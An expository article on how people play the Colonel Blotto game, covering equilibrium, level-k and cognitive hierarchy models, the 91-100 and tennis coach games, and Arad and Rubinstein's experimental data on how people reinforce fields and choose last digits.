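# Level-k reasoning and learning in games with many strategies: how people divide resources in the Colonel Blotto game

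## The Colonel Blotto game and two explanations of how people play it

In the Colonel Blotto game, two players each divide a fixed budget over several fields without seeing the other's division. Whoever puts more on a field wins it. Economists use the game to study how people choose when there are millions of possible strategies, too many to compare one by one.

Most of the evidence on how people play comes from the version of the game in Arad and Rubinstein's *Multi-Dimensional Iterative Reasoning in Action* (2012), which reports an online experiment with more than 6,500 participants. Each player is a colonel who divides 120 troops among six fields. The colonel with more troops on a field wins it, a tie counts as a loss for both, and a player's score is the number of fields won.

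The first allocation that comes to mind is the equal split, 20-20-20-20-20-20. If both players choose it, all six fields tie and neither player scores. The equal split loses five fields to one against 24-24-24-24-24-0, which assigns more to every field except the last. That allocation in turn loses four fields to one against 30-30-30-30-0-0, and neither player wins the sixth field because both leave it empty.

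No fixed allocation is safe. An opponent who knows it can copy it but leave its strongest field empty, which frees at least 20 troops, and add one of those troops to each of the other five fields. The opponent then wins five fields to one.

Arad and Rubinstein give neither player anything for a tied field, whereas most theoretical work on the game gives each player half. Ewerhart and Kaźmierowski (2024), in *An Equilibrium Analysis of the Arad-Rubinstein Game*, cover both rules with one parameter, α. A field is worth 1 to its winner, and a tied field is worth α/2 to each player. When α = 1, the two scores always add up to the number of fields, so one player's gain is the other's loss, and two players who both split their resources equally score three each. Under Arad and Rubinstein's rule, α = 0 and they both score zero. This gives players who might have settled for an equal split a reason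 to think at least a little further, and Ewerhart and Kaźmierowski suspect that this is why Arad and Rubinstein departed from the usual rule.

The French mathematician Émile Borel described the game in 1921, including a case with seven units and three fields. The name "Colonel Blotto" came later. It was in print by 1949, when *Fortune* ran an article by McDonald and Tukey that presented the game as a problem of military strategy. Most present uses are civilian. Paarporn and Marden (2026), in *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma*, list election campaigns that divide money and rallies between districts, firms that divide advertising between regions, and defenders of computer networks who divide protection between many possible targets. Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (2026), in *Not Yet*, add research and development races and sport.

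### How many allocations there are

An allocation of 120 troops to six fields can be written as a row of 120 ones and five bars, where the bars mark the borders between fields. The row has 125 places, and choosing which five hold the bars determines the allocation. There are C(125,5) = 234,531,275 ways to choose 5 places out of 125, so there are that many allocations. A table with a row and a column for every allocation would have about 55 quadrillion cells.

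Many of the possible allocations differ only in the order of the amounts. The allocation 24-24-24-24-24-0 is one of six that differ only in which field stays empty, and six different amounts can be arranged across the six fields in 720 ways. Ewerhart and Kaźmierowski count 436,140 allocations when order is ignored. That is still far too many for a person to survey, and people may not ignore order. Someone who expects opponents to neglect the fields at the edges, for example, has a reason to put troops there.

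### Best response, mixed strategy and equilibrium

A best response is a strategy that earns the most against a given belief about what others do. If a player is sure of facing the equal split, 24-24-24-24-24-0 is a best response, because it wins five fields and winning all six would take 126 troops. So is any other allocation with at least 21 troops on five of the fields, which makes 93,024 best responses in total.

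The best allocation is harder to find when the player is unsure what the opponent will do. Suppose the player thinks the equal split and 24-24-24-24-24-0 are equally likely. Winning five fields against both would take 121 troops, one more than the player has. The best possible average is 4.5 fields, which 25-25-25-25-19-1 achieves by winning four fields against the equal split and five against the other. People can work this out with pencil and paper for two possible opponents, but most would give up if there were a few dozen, each with its own probability.

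In this game a pure strategy is a single allocation. A mixed strategy is a set of probabilities over allocations. For example, a player might toss a coin to choose between 40-40-40-0-0-0 and 0-0-0-40-40-40. Holt and Roth (2004), in *The Nash equilibrium*, point out that a mixed strategy can also describe a population, where each probability is the share of people who make that choice. This reading suits an experiment in which thousands of people each choose once, because no individual has to randomize.

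In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Holt and Roth describe this as a test in which all the players announce their strategies at once and none wants to reconsider. Two equal splits fail the test, since either player could switch to 24-24-24-24-24-0 and win five fields instead of none. Every other pair of fixed allocations in the 120-troop game also fails, because at least one player is winning fewer than five fields and could win five by the copying trick above. An equilibrium must therefore involve mixed strategies, in which players draw their allocations at random and would announce only the probability of each one.

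A smaller game from Ewerhart and Kaźmierowski makes this concrete. Each player has six troops and three fields, and ties count as losses. A player draws one allocation at random:

- 2-2-2, with probability 1/10
- each of the three orderings of 3-3-0, with probability 1/10
- each of the three orderings of 4-1-1, with probability 1/10
- each of the six orderings of 4-2-0, with probability 1/20

Adding up the probabilities for a single field shows that the strategy puts each of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 troops there one time in five. These frequencies are the strategy's marginal distribution on that field. Since the score is a sum over fields, the opponent's strategy affects a player's expected score only through its marginal distributions.

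Against this opponent, one troop on a field beats only an empty field, so it wins with probability 1/5. Two troops win with probability 2/5, and so on up to five troops, which always win. Each of the first five troops on a field therefore adds 1/5 to the expected number of fields won, and a sixth adds nothing. Every allocation of six troops wins 6/5 fields on average, except putting all six on one field, which wins only one. The random draw also wins 6/5 fields on average, so if both players use it, neither can gain by changing.

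Building such a strategy is the hard part. A player cannot draw the amount for each field separately, because the three amounts must add up to six. The player must instead assign probabilities to whole allocations so that the distribution of amounts on each field is uniform.

### Tournaments and majority scoring

Arad and Rubinstein's participants entered a round-robin tournament, in which each player chose one allocation that competed against every other player's. The three players with the highest totals would have their names announced. Arad and Rubinstein chose this format because they expected it to encourage daring and strategic thought.

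In a two-player match, a player aims for a high expected score. In *Strategic Tournaments*, Arad and Rubinstein (2013) model a tournament player as caring only about finishing first. They use an example unrelated to Blotto to show how this difference can change behavior. Each player starts a match with ten points and may give up one point to destroy four of the opponent's, or two points to destroy eight. In a single match, players have no reason to destroy points, because they lose points by doing so and gain none. In a three-player tournament, the only equilibrium is for everyone to destroy as much as possible, because the damage to rivals outweighs the points given up. With five or more players, the equilibrium is for no one to destroy any points.

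Arad and Rubinstein prove that if a tournament's equilibria converge as the number of entrants grows without limit, they converge to an equilibrium of the two-player game. This justifies comparing a tournament of thousands with two-player theory. The comparison is less justified for a tournament within one classroom, since the two kinds of equilibrium can differ substantially when there are few players.

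Another change is to score by majority. Dagaev and colleagues ran round-robin tournaments in which each player divided 100 campaign trips over nine states, a tied state gave half a vote to each side, and the candidate with more votes won the match. Entrants were ranked by matches won, so the margin of victory didn't matter. Against an opponent who plays close to the equal split, with 11 trips in each of the first eight states and 12 in the ninth, the allocation 13-13-13-13-12-12-12-12-0 wins by eight states to one, and 20-20-20-20-20-0-0-0-0 wins by five to four. Each counts as one match won, but if the score were the number of states won, the first allocation would score three points more. Under majority scoring, a player can give up four of the nine states and still win the match, so findings about how many fields people abandon under one scoring rule do not apply directly to the other.

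### Reasoning before a first play and adjustment over many plays

The two main explanations for the allocations people choose are reasoning and learning. In the first, players have no feedback before their first play, so they think about what others are likely to do and choose accordingly. In the second, players see results over many plays and shift towards what has worked. Researchers usually compare both with the one-shot Nash equilibrium, which is the equilibrium of the game played once.

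Equilibrium has this role partly by tradition. Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri (2013), in *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking*, observe that most applications of game theory assume equilibrium, on the grounds either that players will already have learned to play it or that it is a fair approximation to how people think. Neither ground is solid for a first play of Blotto. The players have had no experience to learn from, and Arad and Rubinstein call the equilibrium of their tournament extremely complicated to calculate. Fudenberg and Levine (2016), in *Whither Game Theory*, report that people's first choices in laboratory games do not usually resemble equilibrium, but that play in many games moves towards it once people get feedback.

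Equilibrium is still a useful benchmark. It follows from the rules of the game, with no assumption about where a player's thinking starts or how far it goes, so a theory that needs such assumptions should at least predict better. Holt and Roth add that equilibrium is useful even when people do not play it, because it shows where the incentives to change are. But few economists expected equilibrium on a first play of Blotto, so a reasoning model that predicts first plays better than equilibrium has passed a fairly weak test.

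For the learning explanation to succeed, players' choices should change from round to round in the direction that their feedback rewards. A rule stated in advance should predict this change and reach the players' choices in a realistic number of rounds. Fudenberg and Levine complain that too little is known about the speed of learning. Speed matters here because a simulation that takes millions of rounds to reach people's favourite allocations is weak evidence about people who played once. Data from a single play cannot show learning within the experiment. At most, they are consistent with players having brought habits from similar situations.

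Reasoning has the opposite problem in that it can explain too much. With so many allocations and possible trains of thought, someone could invent a rationale for almost any choice after the fact. A reasoning account therefore has to specify a starting point and steps that a person could take in a few minutes. It should predict which allocations are common and which are rare. Ideally, other evidence would also support it, such as longer decision times for choices that need more steps, or written explanations that match. Arad and Rubinstein concede that their account has many degrees of freedom, but they name results that would refute it, including a spread of choices roughly consistent with equilibrium.

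The two explanations can both be true of the same people. Holt and Roth note that many military, legal and political conflicts happen only once in their exact form, so the participants can rely only on reasoning about each other. When a game is repeated, learning starts from the players' first choices. Crawford and colleagues stress that in games with several equilibria, these choices can determine which one the players reach. An account of first choices is therefore useful in both cases. The best-known candidate is the level-k model, in which players start from a simple choice and reason a few steps beyond it.

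## Level-k reasoning and why it is hard to apply to large strategy sets

The level-k model sorts players by how many steps of reasoning they take. A level-0 player follows a simple rule without thinking about what others will do. A level-1 player expects everyone else to be at level 0 and chooses a best response to that rule. A level-2 player expects everyone else to be at level 1 and best responds to them, and so on. Players above level 0 act sensibly on their beliefs, but these are usually wrong because the other players are not all exactly one level below them.

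To turn this into a prediction, a researcher needs a level-0 rule and the share of players at each level. Write π₀(s) for the probability that a level-0 player chooses strategy s. For each higher k, πₖ puts all its probability on best responses to πₖ₋₁. If αₖ is the share of players at level k, the predicted frequency of s is

α₀π₀(s) + α₁π₁(s) + α₂π₂(s) + …

*Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games* (Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2013) defines a version of level-k reasoning in which level-0 players choose uniformly at random, nobody goes beyond level 2, and levels 1 and 2 each have their own probability of error. A player with several best responses picks one of them uniformly at random. This tie-breaking rule matters a great deal in Blotto, though it hardly matters in games with few strategies.

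Lin (2022), in *Cognitive Hierarchies in Multi-Stage Games of Incomplete Information*, traces the level-k model to Nagel's 1995 experiment on the beauty contest. In this game, each player picks a whole number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to a fixed fraction of the average wins. In equilibrium everyone picks 0, but almost nobody in the experiment did. With a fraction of two-thirds and a large group, level-0 players who choose at random average about 50, so level 1 picks 33, level 2 picks 22 and level 3 picks 15. Stahl and Wilson developed a related model in papers from 1994 and 1995. In their 1995 version, players respond to a mixture of lower levels and people who play the equilibrium.

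### The 91–100 game

Arad and Rubinstein wanted a game in which level-k reasoning would be easy to recognize. In their 91–100 game, two players each request a whole number of shekels from 91 to 100 and receive that amount. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets a bonus of 100 shekels.

Someone who is not thinking about the other player would naturally ask for 100, so 100 is level 0. The best response to 100 is 99, which earns 199 shekels, so 99 is level 1. Likewise, 98 is the best response to 99 and is level 2, and 97 is level 3. Level 1 is still 99 if level 0 picks each of the ten amounts with equal probability, because any request below 100 then has a one-in-ten chance of the bonus, and 99 is the largest such request.

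In equilibrium, by contrast, players mix over all ten amounts. Asking for 100 always earns 100 shekels, so every other request must also earn 100 on average. A player who asks for 99 gives up one shekel and must win the bonus one time in a hundred to make up for it, so the other player must ask for 100 with probability 1%. Asking for 98 gives up two shekels, so the other player must ask for 99 with probability 2%. The pattern continues down to 92, which has probability 9%. These probabilities add up to 45%, leaving 55% for 91.

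Readers of the Israeli business newspaper *Calcalist* played the game online:

| Request | Level | Equilibrium | Readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 1% | 14% |
| 99 | 1 | 2% | 18% |
| 98 | 2 | 3% | 21% |
| 97 | 3 | 4% | 10% |
| 92–96 | | 35% | 19% |
| 91 | | 55% | 18% |

Almost half of them (49%) chose 97, 98 or 99, compared with 9% in equilibrium. Only 18% chose 91. In a parallel experiment, about 160 students explained their choices. The explanations for 99, 98 and 97 matched levels 1, 2 and 3, while students who asked for 92 to 96 had generally followed some simpler rule. The explanations therefore did not support treating a request for 94 as level-6 reasoning, although the choice alone would allow it. Arad and Rubinstein also compared the newspaper readers' requests with the same people's Blotto allocations, to check whether those who reasoned in steps in one game did so in the other.

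An earlier version of the game used amounts from 11 to 20 shekels, with a bonus of 20. Arad and Rubinstein (2012), in *The 11–20 Money Request Game*, had 108 economics students play it for real money, and 74% chose 17, 18 or 19, compared with 45% in equilibrium. Only one student described a fourth step of reasoning. Lindner and Sutter, in *Level-k reasoning and time pressure in the 11-20 money request game*, also found shallow reasoning, which changed little when people played repeatedly. But under time pressure, choices came closer to equilibrium. This is hard to reconcile with the view that longer reasoning leads to equilibrium, although Lindner and Sutter allow that it may be a coincidence.

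### Mixed beliefs and errors

Level-k models make the odd assumption that a player who can think two steps ahead believes everyone else thinks exactly one step ahead. In the cognitive hierarchy model (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2004, *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*), players at level k instead expect a mixture of all the levels below them, from 0 to k − 1. They get the relative sizes of these groups right, but wrongly think that nobody else reasons as far as they do.

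This can change what a level-2 player does. Suppose level-0 players in the 91–100 game ask for 100 and level-1 players ask for 99, and a level-2 player believes that a share q of the others are at level 1 and the rest are at level 0. Asking for 98 earns 98 + 100q on average, and asking for 99 earns 99 + 100(1 − q). The level-2 player should ask for 98 only if q is above 50.5%. Otherwise they ask for 99, and an observer cannot distinguish them from a level-1 player.

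Camerer and colleagues describe the shares of all the levels with one number by assuming that they follow a Poisson distribution, whose mean, τ, is the average number of steps of reasoning. They recommended setting τ at 1.5, which puts 22% of players at level 0, 33% at level 1 and 25% at level 2. Wright and Leyton-Brown fitted the model to ten data sets from earlier experiments and got a value between 0.51 and 0.59, which would put more than half the players at level 0. The choices of students in the 11–20 game fit a value of 2.36. These estimates differ so much that it would be unwise to apply the distribution of levels from one game to another without checking it.

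Quantal level-k, which goes back to Stahl and Wilson's 1994 paper, allows players to make errors. A player chooses each strategy with a probability proportional to e^(λu), where u is the strategy's expected payoff and λ measures how sensitive the player is to payoffs. When λ is zero the choice is random, and as λ grows the player gets closer to always choosing a best response. Errors that lower the payoff more are therefore rarer. In the 91–100 game, a level-1 player with λ = 0.02 who expects a request of 100 asks for 99 about 47% of the time. The same player asks for 100 and 98 almost equally often, because those requests earn 100 and 98 shekels. Level-2 players know that level-1 players make errors, but may misjudge how many.

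Wright and Leyton-Brown compared how well several models predicted choices they had not been fitted to. Quantal level-k did better than level-k, the cognitive hierarchy and the equilibrium-based models, and a simpler variant of it did better still. But some of quantal level-k's fitted parameters made no sense as descriptions of how people reason, so a model can evidently predict choices well without describing the thinking behind them.

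Evidence from the 11–20 game supports including errors in the model. In *Noisy Introspection in the 11–20 Game*, Goeree, Louis and Zhang (2018) replicated the original results, then used several models to predict behavior in five very similar games. The best predictions came from models with "common knowledge of noise", in which players make errors and everyone expects everyone else to make them. The usual pattern of choices therefore does not establish that the basic level-k model is right, even in a game that Arad and Rubinstein designed for level-k reasoning.

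### The tennis coach problem

In the money request games, each player chooses a single number. *The Tennis Coach Problem* (Arad, 2012) applies the level-k model to a game that is closer to Blotto but has few enough strategies to list. Each coach has four tennis players, ranked from 1 (the best) to 4 (the weakest), and assigns one to each of four positions. The team then plays every other team in a tournament. In each position the better player wins a point, and equally good players get half a point each. The coach whose team scores the most points in total wins.

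There are 24 possible line-ups. The natural level 0 is 1234, with the players in order of ability, which is how teams often line up in real life. The level-1 response is 4123. It gives up one match by putting the weakest player against the other team's best, and the other three players each face someone one rank lower and win. Level 2 is 3412, which beats 4123 by three points to one, and level 3 is 2341, which beats 3412 by the same score. Level 4 would be 1234 again, because it beats 2341 by three to one.

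Every line-up has exactly one other that beats it three to one, and no line-up scores more than three points. Arad proves that if more than half of the coaches, but not all of them, choose the same line-up, the one that beats it three to one is the only best response. A coach therefore doesn't need a precise belief about the other coaches' choices to find the best response. Arad also allows for people who start from the reverse order, 4321, which belongs to a separate cycle of four line-ups.

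Three groups of students played the game:

| Line-up | In class, cash prize (113 students) | Online, cash prize (131) | Online, no cash prize (641) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1234 (level 0) | 18.6% | 10.7% | 22.0% |
| 4123 (level 1) | 9.7% | 19.1% | 10.1% |
| 3412 (level 2) | 4.4% | 4.6% | 3.3% |
| 2341 (level 3) | 3.5% | 2.3% | 3.6% |
| 4321 (reverse order) | 12.4% | 7.6% | 8.7% |
| Outside both cycles | 44.3% | 43.5% | 43.2% |

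If everyone chose at random, each line-up would get about 4.2% of the choices. Coaches chose the level-1 line-up at least twice that often, so some of them probably did take one step of reasoning. But they chose the level-2 and level-3 line-ups about as often as chance would predict, or less. More than four in ten coaches chose a line-up that neither starting point can explain.

Students could usually work out a best response when they knew what the other coaches would do. Arad gave 125 of them this information in three imaginary cases, and 81% gave a best response in all three. The trouble seems to have been that most coaches had no belief about the others' choices to respond to. Of 376 students in the largest experiment who clearly explained their choice, 10% described one step of reasoning and 1% described two. Another 18% went by intuition, and 19% said they chose at random or that the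 choice didn't matter. The remaining 52% had some other idea, such as mixing good and bad players.

Another 852 students played a simpler version of the game, and their choices were much the same. In this version, a team scored only if it won three of the four matches, which makes 4123 the only best response even when every other coach chooses 1234. The cognitive hierarchy model does not fit the choices any better. In the online experiment with a cash prize, about a tenth of coaches chose the level-0 line-up. A Poisson distribution with a tenth of players at level 0 has more than a quarter at level 2, yet only 4.6% of these coaches chose 3412, the level-2 line-up.

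Level-k was more useful for predicting which line-ups would succeed. In class, 4123 tied with one other line-up for the highest average score, and in the largest experiment it came first outright. In the remaining experiment, so many coaches chose 4123 that 3412 did best. A few people who reason in steps can therefore affect which line-ups do best, even if most people do something else.

### Level-k in the 120-troop game

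In Arad and Rubinstein's Blotto game, the equal split is the obvious level-0 strategy, and people who choose it decide unusually quickly. Level-k reasoning becomes hard to apply starting at level 1.

A level-1 player can choose any of 93,024 best responses to the equal split. Each one puts at least 21 troops on five of the six fields. Putting exactly 21 on each of those five leaves 15 troops, which can be divided among all six fields in C(20,5) = 15,504 ways, by stars and bars. The player can give up any one of the six fields, so there are 6 × 15,504 = 93,024 best responses. This counts no allocation twice, because a player doesn't have enough troops to put 21 on all six fields. If order doesn't matter, there are still 408 best responses.

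All of these level-1 allocations are equally good against the equal split, so a level-2 player has no single allocation to respond to and needs to know which ones to expect. For example, 22-22-22-22-22-10 wins five fields against 21-21-21-21-21-15 but only the last field against 24-24-24-24-24-0. Arad and Rubinstein think it implausible that players form a belief about the whole collection.

A modeler can fill the gap by assuming that players choose among their best responses with equal probability. The best response to this random mixture is then quick to calculate, since only the marginal distributions matter. It is 29-29-29-29-2-2, in any order, which wins 3.98 fields on average. The model now makes a definite prediction for level 2, but it is hard to believe that people think this way. They would have to imagine 93,024 allocations, treat them as equally likely, and work out how often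 each number of troops wins a field, all within a few minutes.

The usual alternative is a level-0 player who chooses uniformly at random. In the tennis coach problem, this assumption doesn't favor any line-up, because all 24 score two points on average against random play. In Blotto, Arad and Rubinstein reject it because the best response to all possible allocations at once is extremely difficult to calculate. The calculation is certainly difficult for someone who compares allocations directly, but the marginal distribution again simplifies it.

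The number of allocations that put exactly r troops on a given field is C(124 − r, 4), the number of ways to divide the remaining 120 − r troops among the other five fields. This falls as r rises, so a random opponent is less likely to have 11 troops on a field than 10, and less likely to have 12 than 11. Adding a troop to a field changes the result only if the opponent has exactly as many there as the player had before. Each additional troop on a field is therefore worth less than the previous one, so the only best response to uniform random play is the equal split, which wins about 3.53 fields on average.

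Assuming that level-0 players choose at random only moves the problem up a level. The equal split becomes the level-1 choice and its 93,024 best responses become the level-2 choices, so a level-3 player doesn't know which of these to expect. The assumption also implies that players calculate the equal split, which doesn't fit with how quickly people choose it.

### How to choose level 0

Every higher level depends on level 0, so a researcher who can choose level 0 freely can make the model fit too many different results. In Arad's extreme case, the researcher defines level 0 as whatever distribution of choices the experiment produced, and the model fits perfectly without explaining any of those choices.

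Less extreme cases are harder to spot. Arad and Rubinstein discuss a hide-and-seek game to which Crawford and Iriberri fitted a level-k model in 2007. Given the level-0 behavior Crawford and Iriberri assumed, the best fit classified many players as level 3 or 4. Penczynski later examined the arguments players gave in the same game and found that few had reasoned more than two steps and that their starting points differed.

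One reply is to choose the level 0 that stands out most to players and then test it with evidence other than the choice frequencies it is meant to explain. The tennis coach problem shows why this evidence is necessary. If 2341 were level 0, 1234 would be level 1 and 4123 would be level 2, and the model would fit the same share of the choices as before. But 2341 is not an obvious starting point, and none of the students who chose 1234 described it as a response to 2341. These students also decided faster than those who chose 4123, with a median time of 125 seconds compared with 194.

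Researchers have also tried to observe level-0 behavior directly, with conflicting results. *Models of Level-0 Behavior for Predicting Human Behavior in Games* (Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) describes two such attempts using the beauty contest. Agranov, Caplin and Tergiman gave people a reason to choose quickly and then let them revise their choices. The early choices did not differ significantly from random ones. Burchardi and Penczynski had teammates send each other arguments for a choice, then used the messages to identify each person's starting point. These starting points were not random, and higher-level players' beliefs about level-0 play were close to what level-0 players proposed. *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests* (2026) returns to the message method and also covers the 11–20 game.

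Another reply is to estimate a level-0 rule from many games at once, which leaves less room to adjust it to any one of them. Wright and Leyton-Brown did this with 142 two-player games from ten experiments, and they tested each rule on games that they had not used to fit it. In the rule they recommend, level-0 players are more likely to choose a strategy if it has any of these properties:

- It offers the highest payoff that any strategy could earn.
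- It has the best worst case.
- It can lead to the most equal outcome.
- It pays the most if the other player does the same thing.

Equality had by far the largest weight. Replacing random choice with this rule improved the predictions of level-k, the cognitive hierarchy and a quantal version of the cognitive hierarchy. Level-k and the cognitive hierarchy, which had been the weaker models, improved the most. This is good evidence that level-0 players do not choose at random in small games, and that a researcher can learn something about them without tailoring the rule to each game.

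In Blotto, however, the rule barely narrows the choice. If the opponent copies a player's allocation, all six fields tie and both players score zero. Every allocation therefore has the same worst case, can lead to an equal outcome, and earns the same when both players choose it. The only remaining criterion is the highest possible payoff, which is five fields. Any allocation with troops on at least five fields can achieve it if the opponent puts everything on the sixth. About 98% of allocations meet this condition, so the rule cannot distinguish the equal split from hundreds of millions of others.

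Wright and Leyton-Brown deliberately based their level-0 rule only on payoffs, leaving out how a game looks to the people playing it. In Blotto, the equal split attracts people because it is tidy and easy to think of, so salience is a better guide to level 0 than their rule. But a level-2 player who knows where players start still cannot tell which of the 93,024 responses to expect. Some of the tennis coaches avoided this problem by guessing one feature of the other line-ups, for instance that the best players would be in the middle positions, and responding only to that.

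## Choosing the features of an allocation one at a time

Arad and Rubinstein propose that many Blotto players do much the same as these coaches, but for several features in turn. A player decides how many fields to concentrate on, then what kind of numbers to use, then which fields should get the most troops, and finally looks for an allocation that fits these decisions. They call each feature a "dimension" and the whole process multi-dimensional iterative reasoning.

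Choosing features one at a time removes the obstacle to level-k reasoning at level 1. A player who thinks only about the number of strong fields can expect a level-1 opponent to choose five, without imagining any of the 93,024 possible allocations.

### The procedure

Arad and Rubinstein illustrate the procedure with two clothing firms that charged $12 last year for similar designs. The managers of firm A think firm B will expect them to keep their price and will therefore drop its own to $11, so they choose $10. In a separate meeting, they choose a more modern design because they expect firm B to keep last year's. They have used two steps of reasoning for the price and one for the design. Their planners must then find something that looks modern and is cheap to make. The result may not be a best response to anything firm B is likely to do.

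In general terms, the procedure has four parts:

1. The player picks out a few features. Each feature i gives every strategy s a value Tᵢ(s), such as its number of reinforced fields.
2. For each feature, the player has a proper response PRᵢ, a rule of thumb for which value does well against a given value.
3. The player starts from a value that stands out, zᵢ(0), and applies the rule some number of times, so that zᵢ(k) = PRᵢ(zᵢ(k − 1)). The number of steps can be zero, and it can differ between features.
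4. The player looks for a strategy that has all the chosen values.

Arad and Rubinstein don't specify which strategy a player picks when several fit the chosen features, or what the player does when none fits. The second gap matters in Blotto because some features are incompatible. A player who wants to reinforce five fields and use only multiples of ten would need at least 30 troops on each of the five. That makes 150, more than the 120 available, so the player has to give up one of the two features.

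Arad and Rubinstein also deliberately define the proper response loosely. A player might work out the best response to all the strategies with a given value, treating them as equally likely, or respond to one typical strategy with that value. For Blotto, they make a vaguer assumption, that the player roughly guesses what would do best if nearly everyone chose that value.

### How many fields to reinforce

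A field counts as reinforced if it receives more than 20 troops. The starting value is 0 because it comes from the equal split, the only way to use all 120 troops without reinforcing a field.

The proper response to a player who reinforces no fields is to reinforce five, most simply with 24-24-24-24-24-0, which wins five fields against the equal split. Arad and Rubinstein add that if nearly everyone in the tournament chooses the equal split and even one player reinforces five fields, that player averages almost five points, and nobody who reinforces four or fewer can match that average.

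The proper response to reinforcing five fields is to reinforce four, as in 30-30-30-30-0-0. Four strong fields win about four points against a five-field allocation, while five-field allocations win about three against each other. Against the equal split, four strong fields win four points and five strong fields win five. If p₀ is the share of equal splits and p₅ the share of five-field allocations, reinforcing four fields is better when 4p₀ + 4p₅ > 5p₀ + 3p₅, which simplifies to p₅ > p₀.

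Arad and Rubinstein put a question mark beside the third step, from four reinforced fields to three. The argument for it is that 40-40-40-0-0-0 wins three fields against 30-30-30-30-0-0, while four-field allocations average at most three against each other because ties count as losses. But against everyone who stopped at an earlier step, four-field allocations win about four points and three-field allocations only about three. Arad and Rubinstein end the chain at three fields in any case, since reinforcing one or two is a poor reply to opponents who reinforce three or more.

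These rules of thumb are not exact best responses. Against a player who is known to choose 24-24-24-24-24-0, the allocation 30-30-30-30-0-0 wins four fields, but 25-25-25-25-19-1 wins five by beating four of the 24s by one troop each and taking the empty field with one troop. Every allocation that wins five fields here reinforces exactly four, so the rule gives the right number of fields to reinforce, even though its simplest example wins one field fewer than the best response. The rule is less reliable against 21-21-21-21-21-15, which 22-22-22-22-22-10 beats on five fields while reinforcing five. It also ignores that an opponent's strong fields may hold very different numbers of troops.

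A stricter calculation, in which a player best responds to all the allocations with a given number of reinforced fields, treating them as equally likely, shows how doubtful the step to 3 is. The best response to the five-field allocations is 29-29-29-29-2-2, the same four-field allocation as in the level-2 calculation. The best response to the 10,775,850 four-field allocations is 33-33-33-7-7-7, which wins 3.31 fields on average. The best four-field allocation, again 29-29-29-29-2-2, wins 3.28. The next step is therefore 3, but the gain is less than 0.03 of a field. Against the equal split, the three-field allocation wins one field fewer than the four-field one, so four fields would be the better choice if only 3% of opponents split equally. The best response to the three-field allocations also reinforces three fields, so even this version of the chain stops there.

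### The last digit and the order of the fields

The second feature is the last digit of each amount, which Arad and Rubinstein call the unit digit. People who divide 120 troops without much thought tend to use multiples of ten, so the starting value is 0. One troop more than the opponent is enough to win a field. A player who expects 0, 20 and 30 can choose 1, 21 and 31, and a player who expects those amounts can choose 2, 22 and 32.

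This works only if the player also guesses the opponent's tens digit, since 21 loses to 30. A player also cannot raise every digit at once, because the six amounts must add up to 120. Higher digits soon stop indicating more steps of reasoning, and Arad and Rubinstein doubt that anyone arrives at a 7 through seven steps.

The third feature is the order of the amounts, and the theory includes no steps of reasoning for it. One player might fill the fields from first to last in decreasing order, while another puts the largest amounts in the middle, and neither is an obvious starting point. The right response is also unclear. If the opponent is strong in the middle, a player could put even more there to win those fields, or give them up and secure the other four. Players may still think hard about the order, but the theory doesn't predict what they will choose.

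### What the players chose

The first group in the experiment was 4,605 students from 129 game theory classes in 25 countries, who played against their classmates on a teaching website. The second was 1,928 readers of *Calcalist*, who played in 2009 after trying the tennis coach game and the 91–100 game. Everyone chose an allocation once, with no money at stake. Arad and Rubinstein report that results from the website usually resemble those of laboratory experiments with cash payments. They also let players leave troops unused, as a check on attention, and 5.4% of the students and 3.0% of the readers did.

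For the analysis, they pooled all the students into one large tournament. The scores below are average fields won per match, and the times are medians in seconds:

| Reinforced fields | Step | Students | Score | Time | Readers | Score | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 12% | 2.24 | 113 | 11% | 2.04 | 79 |
| 5 | 1 | 8% | 3.15 | 182 | 14% | 2.92 | 135 |
| 4 | 2 | 26% | 3.08 | 192 | 33% | 3.05 | 143 |
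| 3 | 3? | 22% | 2.95 | 189 | 22% | 2.89 | 128 |
| 2 | | 19% | 2.59 | 163 | 13% | 2.54 | 124 |
| 1 | | 12% | 1.73 | 149 | 7% | 1.73 | 110 |

These choices are far from random. If players had picked each possible allocation with equal probability, 59% would have reinforced one or two fields, 36% three, fewer than 5% four, and only about one in 2,500 five. Players actually reinforced four fields about six times as often as that, and five fields at least 200 times as often.

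The scores fit the reasoning behind the second step surprisingly well. Four fields should score higher than five only when five-field players outnumber equal splitters. Among the readers, 14% were five-field players and 11% were equal splitters, and four fields scored higher. Among the students, the shares were 8% and 12%, and five fields scored higher. The fit could partly be luck, since most opponents in both groups were neither five-field players nor equal splitters.

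The response times support the view that the equal split is a quick, instinctive choice and that players who reinforced three, four or five fields thought for longer. They provide much less evidence about the steps of reasoning in between. The median time for students who reinforced four fields was 10 seconds longer than for those who reinforced five, but the standard errors of the two medians are 5.7 and 10.1 seconds, so the difference could easily be noise. People who reinforced only one or two fields also took considerably longer than those who chose the equal split, which suggests that they were deliberating too.

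Last digits show a similar pattern:

| Last digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 62% | 10% | 3% | 2% | 4% | 12% | 1% | 1% | 2% | 4% |
| Readers | 56% | 13% | 5% | 2% | 5% | 11% | 1% | 1% | 2% | 4% |

Most of the 1s came from the amounts 1 and 21, and most of the 2s from 2 and 22, which players would choose to beat 0 and 20. The 5s were frequent because many players used only multiples of five, and others chose 21-21-21-21-21-15, where the 15 uses up the remaining troops. The 4s came largely from people who put 24 on five fields, and the 9s were mostly what remained after players used 1s on other fields.

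About 45% of all participants used only multiples of ten, and their median time was 137 seconds among the students and 106 among the readers. The medians were 214 and 153 seconds for players who used a 1 or a 2 at least once, who made up between 30% and 38% of participants, and 170 and 127 seconds for everyone else. This difference is clearer than the one between four and five fields, although six unusual numbers that add up to 120 also take longer to write down than round ones.

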